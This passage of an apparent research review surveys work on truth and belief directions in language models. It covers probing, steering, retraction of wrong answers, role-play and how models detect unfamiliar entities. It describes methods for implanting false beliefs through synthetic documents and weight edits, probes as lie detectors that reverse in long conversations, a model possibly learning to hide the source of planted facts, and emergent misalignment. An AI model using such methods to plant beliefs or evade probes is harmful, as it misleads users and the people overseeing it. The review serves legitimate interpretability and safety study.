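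Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, report a direction with no useful effect. They tested Minerva-7B, an Italian and English chat model, on 25 facts, introducing a falsehood about each in five ways. When a prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model answered wrongly on between one and four of the facts. When the prompt took the falsehood for granted, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", the model answered as if it were true on 18.

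In 25 of the 29 wrong answers across all five versions, a variant of the logit lens still ranked the true word among the top ten in the model's later layers. Davide and Collovà tried to restore the correct answer in these 25 cases by erasing different directions from layers 19 to 29:

| Direction erased | Correct answers restored | Outputs changed |
|---|---|---|
| The false word ("London") | 11 of 25 | 22 |
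| The true word ("Paris") | 0 of 25 | 12 |
| A truth probe | 0 of 25 | 3 |
| A random direction | 0 of 25 | 7 |

Two people judged the results for the false word and the random direction without knowing which direction had been erased. Erasing the false word also made three answers worse. The truth probe, trained on 640 prompts about other facts, could tell true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy. Davide and Collovà conclude that being able to read a property from activations does not imply control over what the model says.

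That conclusion is sound in general, but this experiment is a weak test of it. The probe reached 77% accuracy at layer 10 but about 61% in the later layers, where the direction was erased. The probe also used logistic regression, which gave directions with weak effects in Llama-2-13B. More fundamentally, it is unclear why erasing this direction should help. If the direction marks a premise as false, erasing it removes the signal the model would need to correct the user. A better test would push the activations further towards "false".

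Erasing the direction for "London" makes that particular word harder for the model to produce. The true answer was already a candidate, and the model sometimes gave it once the false word was suppressed. The comparison therefore shows that intervening on a word differs from intervening on a judgement about truth, but it comes from one model, and 18 of the 25 prompts used the same kind of presupposition.

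### Taking back an answer

A judgement about truth should influence a decision more when the decision depends on it. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied one such decision, whether a model immediately retracts an answer it has just given. A model asked to name a politician born in New York City might wrongly answer "Hillary Clinton". They kept such answers only if the model's replies to separate questions, such as where Clinton was born, showed that it had the information to reject them.

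Even so, the models rarely retracted these answers. On this dataset, Llama-3.1-8B retracted 26% of its wrong answers, Olmo2-7B 13% and Qwen2.5-7B 11%. Yang and Jia trained linear probes on right and wrong answers from other question-answering datasets and applied them at the end of each new answer. The probes were not very good at predicting whether the answer was correct, but much better at predicting whether the model would retract it. When the model failed to retract a mistake, its activations usually resembled those for correct answers, despite what it said when asked separately.

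For steering, they used the difference in means between right and wrong answers and added or subtracted it only at the last token of the answer. Yang and Jia call this a belief direction, although whether it deserves the name is a separate question. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the model retracted, and precision is the share of its retractions that concerned wrong answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

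| Steering | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Towards "incorrect" | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Towards "correct" | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The other two models responded in the same way. The effect was much larger than the one Ying and colleagues found on factual questions, but the fall in precision matters as much as the rise in recall. Yang and Jia aimed for equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If the numbers were equal, the steered model also withdrew about 87% of its correct answers, up from 3%. The vector made the model treat almost any answer as wrong and did not help it identify which answers were actually wrong.

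This success is compatible with the failure in Minerva. Yang and Jia pushed activations along the direction, in layers and at strengths they had chosen for their effect, and measured retraction, which depends on whether the answer seems right. Davide and Collovà erased a direction and looked for a specific missing fact. Retracting is the same decision for every question, but correcting an answer requires a fact specific to that question.

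The steered Llama model often went on to supply relevant facts. In one case, after naming Giannina Braschi as a poet born in Panama City, it added that she was born in San Juan. Without steering, the model ended its reply immediately after 74% of answers. Steering towards "incorrect" reduced this to 0.2%, so the model could continue with details that contradicted the answer. To test whether this explained the whole effect, Yang and Jia added the word "is" after each answer so that the model had to continue. Recall without steering rose to 0.57, and steering raised it to 0.97, so steering did more than keep the model writing.

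They traced much of the remaining effect to attention. An attention head reads a value vector from each earlier token, and the weight it assigns to that token determines how much the vector counts. Copying only the steered value vectors at the end of the answer into an unsteered model gave a recall of 0.98, compared with 0.59 for copying the steered weights of the heads that had changed most. Steering therefore seems to work mainly by changing what later tokens read from the answer, and much less by increasing the answer's attention weights.

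The same direction still worked after fine-tuning. Yang and Jia trained Llama to say whether each answer was correct, which raised recall to 0.85 with a precision of 0.78. The original probes predicted correctness better than before, which suggests that training had brought the model's internal judgement closer to the facts it could recall. Steering the fine-tuned model towards "incorrect" with the original vectors still made it reject every wrong answer, but precision fell to 0.50.

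They also tried the vector on 188 mathematics problems that Llama had got wrong, steering at the first mistake and the nine tokens before it. Pushing towards "incorrect" led to the right final answer in 38% of cases, and pushing towards "correct" did so in 18%. Disturbing the calculation was therefore enough to fix some of the mistakes, so the difference of about 20 percentage points is a better estimate of the direction's own effect than the full 38%.

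## Whether a truth direction represents what the model believes

Yang and Jia used what they called a belief direction to make models retract answers. But a direction can separate true statements from false ones, and even change what a model does with them, without representing a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

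Decision theorists usually infer people's beliefs from their choices. Someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. This method doesn't work for a language model, because it can't receive the dollar and may have no preference for money. But researchers can read and edit every activation in a model, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal state that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses, along with other information, to produce its output.

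Some critics object that a system trained only to predict the next word can't have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of training with the means of achieving it. Tracking what is true may be a good way to predict text. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproduction, and they still came to track the truth about some things.

### Four conditions

Accuracy means the state should mostly be right about things the model ought to know. If true beliefs help explain why models perform well, a state that is usually wrong isn't worth calling a belief. Marks and Tegmark's probes meet this standard, since they worked well on new topics. Azaria and Mitchell's probes fail because their accuracy on common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the set included negations, even after some training on other negated sentences.

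High accuracy doesn't show that a truth direction represents what the model believes, because researchers can only measure accuracy on questions with settled answers. On those questions, a probe might instead be detecting what is widely believed or easy to check online.

Coherence requires a probe's readings for related sentences to be logically consistent. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1. It should give the same reading to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and its readings should remain consistent when sentences are joined by "and". Directions trained on both affirmative and negated statements are more coherent than those trained on affirmative statements alone.

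Researchers can test whether a direction is coherent, meaning that it gives roughly opposite readings for a sentence and its negation, without knowing which of the two is true. Burns and colleagues' method, CCS, relies on this. But coherence alone does not show that a direction represents what the model believes, since a direction representing "most Westerners believe this" would also pass the test.

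Uniformity means that the same way of reading the state should work for every subject. Ying and colleagues' probe for definitions passes this test on empirical statements. The probes they trained on a model pretending to be dishonest fail, because they classified ordinary statements better with their predictions reversed, and Herrmann and Levinstein count a reversed direction as a different way of reading. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they require uniformity partly for researchers' convenience. A model that tracked truth differently in each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but they would be hard to read in a new subject.

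The last condition, use, requires the state to guide what the model writes in the way a belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", then asking the model what to take out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was using that representation to reach its answer. Marks and Tegmark's interventions pass a simpler version of this test, where the model only labels a statement as true or false. Ying and colleagues' general direction does poorly because it had almost no effect on factual answers.

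Use is also the hardest condition to test, because a model can use true beliefs either to inform people or to deceive them. An experimenter who doesn't know which the model is trying to do can't always predict how a change in its beliefs should affect its answers.

Of the directions tested so far, the one Marks and Tegmark derived from statements about cities and their negations comes closest to meeting all four conditions. But they tested it on short statements in short prompts, and a belief should also persist when the context changes.

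### A reading that reverses during a conversation

People's beliefs usually stay the same until they learn something relevant. Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether to require this of language models. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that readings along a truth direction can reverse for the same question within a few exchanges.

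Most of their experiments used Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from Google. They gave the model a yes/no question, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, followed by one of the two answers, and recorded the activations at the answer. A linear probe then learned to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. With φ for the probe's score, they measured

margin = Σ [φ(question, factual answer) − φ(question, other answer)]

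adding up the differences over a set of questions. A positive margin means that the probe gives factual answers higher scores, and a negative one means that it has them the wrong way round.

The user told the model that it was opposite day, and the model gave two false answers, one of them that the Earth is larger than the Sun. The first probe then scored false answers to new science questions above true ones. It may have been detecting the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, still labelled by factual truth, so that the new probe had to work both with and without the opposite-day instruction.

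They then tested the new probe during two longer conversations. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually presents itself as a god. Gemma had not written either conversation, but the researchers replayed them as though it had. The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same in both, while the margin for questions about the topic of the conversation became negative. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

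| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The consciousness questions are open to dispute, because scoring them assumes the model has no subjective experience. The chakra questions are less ambiguous, and the reversal there was at least as clear. A conversation in which Gemma wrote its own replies to nearly the same user messages about consciousness had a similar effect to the replayed one. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma also showed the reversal, but the 4-billion-parameter one hardly changed.

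This is a serious problem for using a fixed direction as a lie detector. After the chakras conversation, the probe would classify false claims as factual. Swapping its true and false labels wouldn't help, because it still classified general facts correctly. CCS was even less reliable. After a long conversation, it often did worse than chance on general facts too.

If the probe was working and the model had changed its mind, it did so without good evidence from either conversation. The readings also changed more easily than beliefs based on evidence should. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. When the researchers added an exchange to the chakras conversation in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the readings moved part of the way back.

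Steering was unreliable too. Influencing an answer requires editing the activations before the model gives it, so Lampinen and colleagues trained another probe at that point to predict whether the answer would be "Yes". With no earlier conversation, pushing the activations along this probe's direction made "Yes" more likely for the chakra questions, but after the chakras conversation, the same push made "No" more likely. For the consciousness questions, it shifted answers the same way in both contexts. So a vector that works in short prompts may have the opposite effect in a longer conversation, and success in one long conversation doesn't guarantee success in another. However, this experiment used a different direction at a different token, so it doesn't show whether the factuality direction affects the answers.

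### Whose view the direction represents

Lampinen and colleagues think the changes fit role-play better than a change in what the model believes. On this reading, the direction still represents truth as seen by the character the model is playing. That would explain why the readings followed the speaker in the scripted argument. It would also explain why a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun had very little effect, since a model can tell a story without playing someone who believes it.

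If playing a character is enough to change the readings, a model playing Charles Darwin should represent the scientific errors of his time as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* with ten historical figures and five typical people of an era. For each character, they collected false statements the character would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and false statements on similar topics the character would have rejected.

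They used several methods to make Llama 3.3 70B play the characters, from a system prompt to further training. To compare probe readings, they set the average for false statements to 0 and the average for true ones to 1. They also had the model assert one of the character's false beliefs and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A separate test checked whether the model used the belief to answer related questions. The results after three kinds of training were:

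| Training | Shift in probe reading | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first method trains the model on 300 answers written in the character's voice. Character training goes further, starting from a written description of the character's outlook and adding passages in which the character reflects on itself. Emergent misalignment, which isn't role-play in the same sense, occurs when training on a narrow set of harmful examples, here bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. The probe reading in the last row also comes from different statements, which deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

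Even so, the first row is strong evidence that a model can play a character without representing that character's beliefs as true. After this training, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time. It defended 65% of the true statements that the character would have accepted, so it didn't simply give in to every challenge. It often withdrew the false claims while staying in character. A system prompt alone also produced convincing characters with little change in the readings.

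Role-play had some effect on the readings. It lowered the scores of all the false statements, but by a smaller amount for those the character would have believed. The readings were also related to behaviour. The model defended about 7% of statements that scored one standard deviation below the average, and 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above it.

These results support only part of Lampinen and colleagues' explanation. They show that what a model says in character can differ from what a probe classifies as true. But if role-play alone hardly changes the probe's readings, it can't fully explain why they reversed in Gemma. The two studies' results may differ because the model in the Gemma conversations had already made claims about the topic, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues' prompts mainly established who was speaking. Another possible reason is that Lampinen and colleagues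 read the activations at the model's answer, while Sturgeon and colleagues read them at the end of a statement in the user's message, although moving the statement to the model's side of the conversation made little difference. Neither study tested these explanations.

Training can also change the direction itself. In the 70B model, the truth direction's average cosine similarity with the original was 0.40 after character training and 0.58 after emergent misalignment. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore trained a new probe for each trained model. A direction found in one version of a model may not measure truth well in the next, even if both versions have a direction that separates true statements from false ones.

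### Teaching a model something false

Character training changes many things at once, so a cleaner test is to teach a model a single false fact and see whether the model treats it like the facts it had already learned. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) defines belief depth as the degree to which a model does this, and compares three ways of teaching a false fact to Llama 3.3 70B.

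The simplest method was a system prompt, the most effective of 20 attempts to persuade the model. The second was AlphaEdit, a recent method that, like ROME, edits the weights directly. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning. Another model wrote news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the false fact as true, and the researchers trained the target model on 40,000 of these mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

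They taught the model 24 false facts of four kinds. The first kind concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025. The second gave plausible but false accounts of earlier events. The third were technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. The fourth contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

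To test generality, the researchers asked questions that depended on the fact without mentioning it. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate the bakery's maintenance budget. Models that had learned a fact from a prompt or from documents usually applied it. Edited models often did not, even though the researchers had broken each story into single facts to suit the editing method. Models edited with ROME had similar trouble with the consequences of the edits.

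Slocum and colleagues tested whether false facts given in a prompt or taught through documents would hold up when challenged. They told the models that they had learned something false and should answer from first principles, asked them to find errors in a text that contained the false fact, and had another model argue against it over four turns. The prompt lost most of its effect, but most facts taught through documents survived, and the models sometimes tried to persuade the other model that the fact was true. Letting a Qwen model reason for longer, up to 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference.

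Documents worked less well for teaching facts that contradicted basic knowledge. A model taught the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The question of whether this model believes the law may not have a single answer.

To measure the third part of belief depth, the researchers used a linear probe trained on general knowledge. They counted a false fact as successfully taught if the probe classified the false statement as true and the original statement as false. Facts taught through documents usually passed, except the most blatantly false ones. Facts given in the prompt usually passed too, although the model soon abandoned them under pressure. A standard truth probe can therefore classify a statement as true even when the model doesn't stably believe it.

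This also differs from the results for historical characters, where prompting barely changed the readings. The reason may be that the prompts in this study argued for a particular fact, whereas the character prompts described a person.

The probe might have missed a difference between the false facts and real knowledge. To check, Slocum and colleagues taught a smaller Llama model 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts that they did not teach it. They trained a probe to tell true from false on 59 of the 60 facts, then tested it on the remaining one. This stricter probe could still identify most of the false facts. It failed on all those about events after the training data ended and on three of the five about earlier events, so it could not distinguish the most plausible false facts from real knowledge.

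A model can represent a fact differently without disbelieving it. The researchers found that the stricter probe responded partly to how normal a text seemed. Their synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have responded to this difference. Teaching true facts by the same method removed some differences of this kind, but probably not all.

Training on synthetic documents has to be repeated for every new set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid this in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* by training one model to accept any fact that appears in a marked slot in its prompt. Each training document was written as if a false fact were true, and the slot before it stated that fact. They then put new facts in the slot and asked the model about them.

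The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of replies that act on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it rose from 0.09 in the original Qwen3-8B to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Part of the increase arises because the measure counts a reply that attributes a false claim to the prompt as a failure, even though this may be a sensible way to handle unfamiliar information. In another test, the original model acted on 30% of the facts, but on only 8% without citing the prompt.

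One of the test facts was that New York City is the capital of Canada and is in the Himalayas. A model asked to plan a visit to Canada's capital would pass only if it allowed for the altitude. On indirect questions and estimates, the trained model often came close to models trained on documents about a single fact. Under repeated challenge, it held to the facts less consistently than they did, and it again did worst on blatantly false facts and on events after its training data ended. All the facts in the main tests came from the same generator as the training facts, and belief rates were lower on two public datasets.

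Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, to count how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the model's middle layers as it wrote. In the original model, these words appeared more often with a false fact in the slot than with an empty prompt. In the trained model, they appeared no more often with a false fact than with a true one. But for false statements outside the slot, they also appeared less often than in the original model, so training may have weakened the signal generally as well as making the model accept the slot's contents.

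The researchers also rewarded the model directly for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised the belief rate further, but they warn that the model may only have learned to hide where the fact came from. The belief, if it is one, also depends on the slot. With the training settings they chose, the model was no more likely than before training to assert a false fact when the slot was absent. This model holds a belief for only one conversation, unlike a model trained on documents about one fact, which carries that fact into every conversation.

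### Belief as a probability distribution

A different line of research uses "belief" to mean a probability distribution over possible explanations of what the model has read so far. This distribution is meant to change with the prompt, because some explanations become more likely and others less as the model reads more text.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, for example with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the distribution. The model had inferred the mean and standard deviation, although the prompt stated neither.

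The researchers then varied the mean from 300 to 700 and found that the activations lay along a curve. Changing the spread produced another curve. Linear probes could tell nearby means apart, but a probe that separated 300 from 350 was less useful at higher means. A single direction therefore can't represent the whole range well.

The curve also matters for steering. To move the model's belief from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500, the researchers added half the difference between the mean activations for 300 and 700. The predictions moved towards 500, but their spread was far larger than the correct value of 100. When the researchers followed the curve instead, the spread stayed much closer to 100.

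A toy example shows one way this could happen. Suppose a model considers only three possible means, 300, 500 and 700, and its activation lists their probabilities. Certainty about each mean is (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1), respectively. Halfway along the straight line from certainty about 300 to certainty about 700 is (½, 0, ½), which means "either 300 or 700". The average there is 500, but the standard deviation is about 224 instead of 100. To reach certainty about 500, the activation has to leave the line and go through (0, 1, 0).

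In this example, the path between the means bends even though each probability has its own axis. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that models represent some probabilities linearly. The experiments used hidden Markov models, simple processes that move between hidden states and emit a letter at each step.

Suppose such a process has two states, A and B. It emits F with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and after each letter it switches state with probability 0.1. If the states are equally likely to begin with, seeing an F raises the probability of A to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. Allowing for a possible switch before the next letter, it is about 0.75. In general, with η for the list of state probabilities, the update after a letter x is

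η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x and moving from one given state to another. Balcells and colleagues call η the belief state, because it contains all the information in the earlier letters about what comes next.

They gave six open models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 such processes. Late in the sequences, linear probes could read the correct belief state from the activations. At the best layer, the probes explained between 83% and 99% of its variance, depending on the model and the process, while probes trained on shuffled belief states explained almost none. Describing a belief state over several hidden states takes several numbers, so it occupies a small subspace instead of a single direction.

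The models also seem to use this subspace. When Balcells and colleagues patched or steered activations within it, predictions stayed about as good as the unedited models'. Substituting an unrelated belief state made predictions much worse. This is better evidence of use than there is for most truth directions, partly because the correct belief and its effect on the next letter are known exactly.

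But these beliefs are about the process that produced the prompt, not about whether a sentence is true. A model can correctly infer the hidden state behind a string of letters without having any belief about whether Paris is in France. Sarfati and colleagues also limit their conclusions to numerical tasks, because it is much harder to say which quantities a model should infer from ordinary text.

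The same idea may still help explain the reversals in conversation. A long exchange in which the model praises chakras is good evidence about what kind of speaker is producing the text, even though it is poor evidence about chakras. If the model updated its estimate of the speaker, its answers would change without any change in the facts stored in its weights, and it would return to its original answers in a new conversation. Lampinen and colleagues mention earlier work that interprets such changes as updates about hidden features of the context, but they did not identify the mechanism behind the changes they found.

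## Knowing a fact, knowing that one knows it, and saying it

A chat model may have the birth year of the basketball player LeBron James in its weights and still decline to give it. It may also make up an answer about a player it has no information on. Its response depends partly on whether its activations mark the name as one it has facts about. Researchers have found directions for this as well. These directions are a good test of the contrast between behaviour and facts, because the behaviour they control is the model's access to its facts.

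### Directions for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such directions in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities taken from Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and they left out the rest. A lucky guess could put an entity in the wrong group, but the researchers needed only a rough division.

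They then used sparse autoencoders to break down the residual stream at the last token of each name. Each of an autoencoder's learned directions got a score:

s = (share of known entities on which it is active) − (share of unknown entities on which it is active)

A direction that was active on 90% of known players and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.8 for players, the difference between the two rates. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for detecting unknown entities. To avoid directions that worked only for one type of entity, such as films, the researchers took each direction's lowest score across the four types and chose the direction whose lowest score was highest.

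The best directions came from the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity direction was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine", while the known-entity direction was active on "Yellow Submarine". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-entity directions were active more often and the known-entity ones less often.

Although the autoencoders were trained on the base models, their directions also affected the chat models. Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, and steered it at the end of the entity's name and at the template tokens that followed. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the model decline nearly every question, for all four entity types. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly. In one case, the unsteered model declined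 a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, while the steered model invented an answer. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers changed the weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar but weaker results.

These counts all come from questions that the model should decline. For known entities, the paper gives an example in which the steered model refuses to answer a question about a famous basketball player. The added vectors were also about twice as long as the activations they changed, which is a very large intervention. This objection about size does not apply to the experiment on the weights.

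*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) repeats the steering on 400 questions about unknown entities, at the lower end of the published strengths. With steering, the model declined 316 questions, up from 132; 197 switched from an answer to a refusal and 13 switched the other way. It rejected the question's premise in 105 steered replies, up from 43, for example by saying that the entity did not exist. The vector can therefore make a model deny that something exists as well as say that it doesn't know.

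In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), steering the model towards "unfamiliar" on 42 known entities raised its refusal rate from 24% to 100%. Steering it towards "familiar" on unknown and made-up entities lowered the rate from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies for them. The refusal rate changed steadily with steering strength. The paper also tested a separate refusal direction in a late layer. Steering away from refusal along this direction halved the refusals for unfamiliar entities, but steering towards refusal had no effect on well-known ones.

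### A detector that barely steers

Some directions detect unknown names without controlling how the model responds to them. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), one direction separates fake entities from real ones perfectly from layer 5 onwards, but adding it barely changes whether the model declines to answer. A different direction produces refusals but detects fake entities only weakly. Across four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.12 to 0.20.

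Steering along the detection direction even made the model's fabrications worse. The paper attributes this to a mechanism that copies the entity's name into the output and overwhelms the signal that the name is fake. Rotating the direction by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction raised one kind of refusal from 13% to 60% on a held-out test. The rotated vector still had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the original, so a small component of a steering vector can account for most of its effect.

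This seems to conflict with the success of Ferrando and colleagues, who also chose their directions for detection. One possible explanation is that fake names differ from real ones in many ways, including how unusual their spelling is, so many directions could detect them perfectly but only some would carry the signal the model uses.

### How the direction blocks recall

In the usual account of recall, attention heads at the end of the prompt extract an entity's attributes from the last token of its name. Ferrando and colleagues found this arrangement in Gemma 2 and saw that these heads attended more to known entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction at a name reduced the heads' attention to that name, even when it was famous, and adding the known-entity direction increased their attention. The effects of the unknown-entity directions were smaller in the 9-billion-parameter model.

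A head decides how much to read from a position by comparing a query vector q, computed at the end of the prompt, with a key, computed from the activation h at that position. Leaving out normalisation, and with W for the matrix that produces the key, adding αd to the activation gives the score

q·W(h + αd) = q·Wh + α(q·Wd)

The last term does not contain h, so for a given query it changes the score by the same amount whether the name is "LeBron James" or "Yellow Submarine". Suppose the name scores 3 and the only other position scores 1. Softmax then gives the name 88% of the head's attention. If steering lowers the name's score by 4, its share drops to 12%. If the head would add 5 to the score for "basketball" with all its attention on the name, its contribution falls from 4.4 to 0.6.

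The vector can have this effect without containing "basketball" or any other fact. The attribute may still be present at the end of the name, but the position that produces the answer barely attends to it. Increasing attention to an unknown name can't supply an attribute that isn't there, so the model has to guess. This fits the fixed-average argument, since the same change can block access for every entity.

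The experiments don't establish that lower attention causes the model to refuse, because the direction might reduce attention and trigger a refusal through separate mechanisms.

Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model, "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", and similar questions about other entities. The unedited model leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction made "Yes" less likely for known entities, and adding the known-entity direction made it slightly more likely for unknown ones. The same directions therefore have some influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge, but those answers are a poor guide to whether it has the facts.

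### A familiar name without an answer

In a 2025 study on Anthropic's research site, Transformer Circuits Thread, Lindsey and colleagues drew attribution graphs for a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. These graphs trace how features in the model raise or lower one another's activity on the way to a particular word of output. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku produced an apology and a statement that it could find no record of him. Given the same question as plain text to continue, without the chat format, it produced "Pickleball".

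The graphs suggest that refusing is the default in a chat. Any question in the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen that group. A well-known name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and let the model say "Basketball". When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport or, in some cases, chess. Suppressing those features for Jordan sometimes led to replies such as "Hypothetical".

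In the reverse test, activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also generally had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

This circuit can fail when a model has facts about a person but not the one the user wants. Haiku was asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it gave a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, and they inhibited the refusal. Suppressing these features enough made Haiku decline to answer. Haiku declined the same question about a less famous researcher, Josh Batson, without any intervention.

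A signal about the answer would be more useful than one about the name. Ferrando and colleagues looked for the first kind in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, just before it began to answer. Their best autoencoder direction separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 and was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information.

### Being right and declining to answer

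In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested whether the signal that a model will answer correctly differs from the signal that it will decline to answer. The study mainly compared Qwen3-1.7B with Llama 3.2 3B. The probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

A probe that seems to detect what a model knows may only be detecting the kind of question. Questions that mention 2025, for instance, are harder for a model whose training data ended earlier. Kazei compared each probe with classifiers given only the question's text, and counted only the accuracy the probe added to the best of these. On PopQA and TriviaQA, two public sets of factual questions, the correctness probe added 24.9 and 21.3 percentage points in Llama, but only 4.4 and 9.6 in Qwen3-1.7B. It added 5.8 points on PopQA in Qwen3-4B, which is larger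 than the Llama model, so size does not explain the difference.

Refusals might explain it, though. Llama declined 63% of the PopQA questions and Qwen3-1.7B only 2%. Because a refusal counted as "not correct", a probe that detected upcoming refusals would have looked like a good probe for correctness in Llama. Kazei removed the refusals and repeated the test, then trained another probe to detect refusals directly. These were the percentage points that each probe added in Llama:

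| Probe | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers against all other replies | 24.9 | 21.3 |
| Correct against wrong answers, without refusals | 20.8 | 17.7 |
| Refusals against all other replies | 18.4 | 25.4 |

About 83% of the correctness signal remained without the refusals, so Llama's activations carry more than an early sign that the model will decline to answer. The signal also generalised fairly well. When Kazei trained a correctness probe on one set of questions and tested it on others, Llama's probe kept about four fifths of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. On average, the probes for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B kept none of this advantage.

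Kazei describes Llama's abstention signal as independent of its correctness signal, but the tests don't establish this. Llama probably declines many questions it would have got wrong, so a probe for refusals could partly detect the same uncertainty. Nobody removed the correctness signal to see how much of the abstention signal was left. Llama's developers had trained it to decline questions it answered confidently but wrongly. Kazei suspects this training produced the clearer signals, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

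For steering, Kazei switched to Qwen3-1.7B and a new set of 784 questions. Kazei took the vector from a probe for refusals and added it once, at the last token of the prompt. The push towards refusal was 0.9 times the average length of the activations, and the push away from it was 1.2 times that length. Each row of the table covers 30 questions.

| Original reply | Pushed towards refusal | Pushed away from refusal |
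|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 97% open like a refusal, but only 30% are refusals overall | 10% are refusals |
| Refusal | All are still refusals | 77% are wrong answers |
| Correct answer | 63% open like a refusal, but 57% are still correct | 93% are still correct |

Most of the openings that steering induced did not lead to a refusal. One steered reply began "As of 2024", as Qwen's refusals often do, and then named the wrong director for the film "Emilia Pérez". Without steering, the model had named a different wrong director. Making "As" the first word, with no change to the activations, turned 37% of the wrong answers into refusals. The vector therefore seems to affect the whole reply mainly by changing its first word.

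When steered away from refusal, Qwen3-1.7B invented answers instead of revealing hidden facts. But all its refusals concerned events after its supposed training cutoff, so it probably had little to reveal. Unlike Haiku, it attempts an answer by default and declines mainly when a question looks too recent. Kazei found no feature that marked its made-up answers.

Steering along Qwen's correctness direction did not make it more accurate. At the largest strengths, 17% of its wrong answers became correct whether Kazei pushed towards "correct" or towards "incorrect", and the changes were mostly on the same few questions. Either push probably disturbed the model enough to change its answer where the right one was already a close second. This is weak evidence about correctness directions in general, because Qwen's correctness signal was poor. Kazei did not test this in Llama, where the signal was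 much clearer.

### Facts that a model withholds

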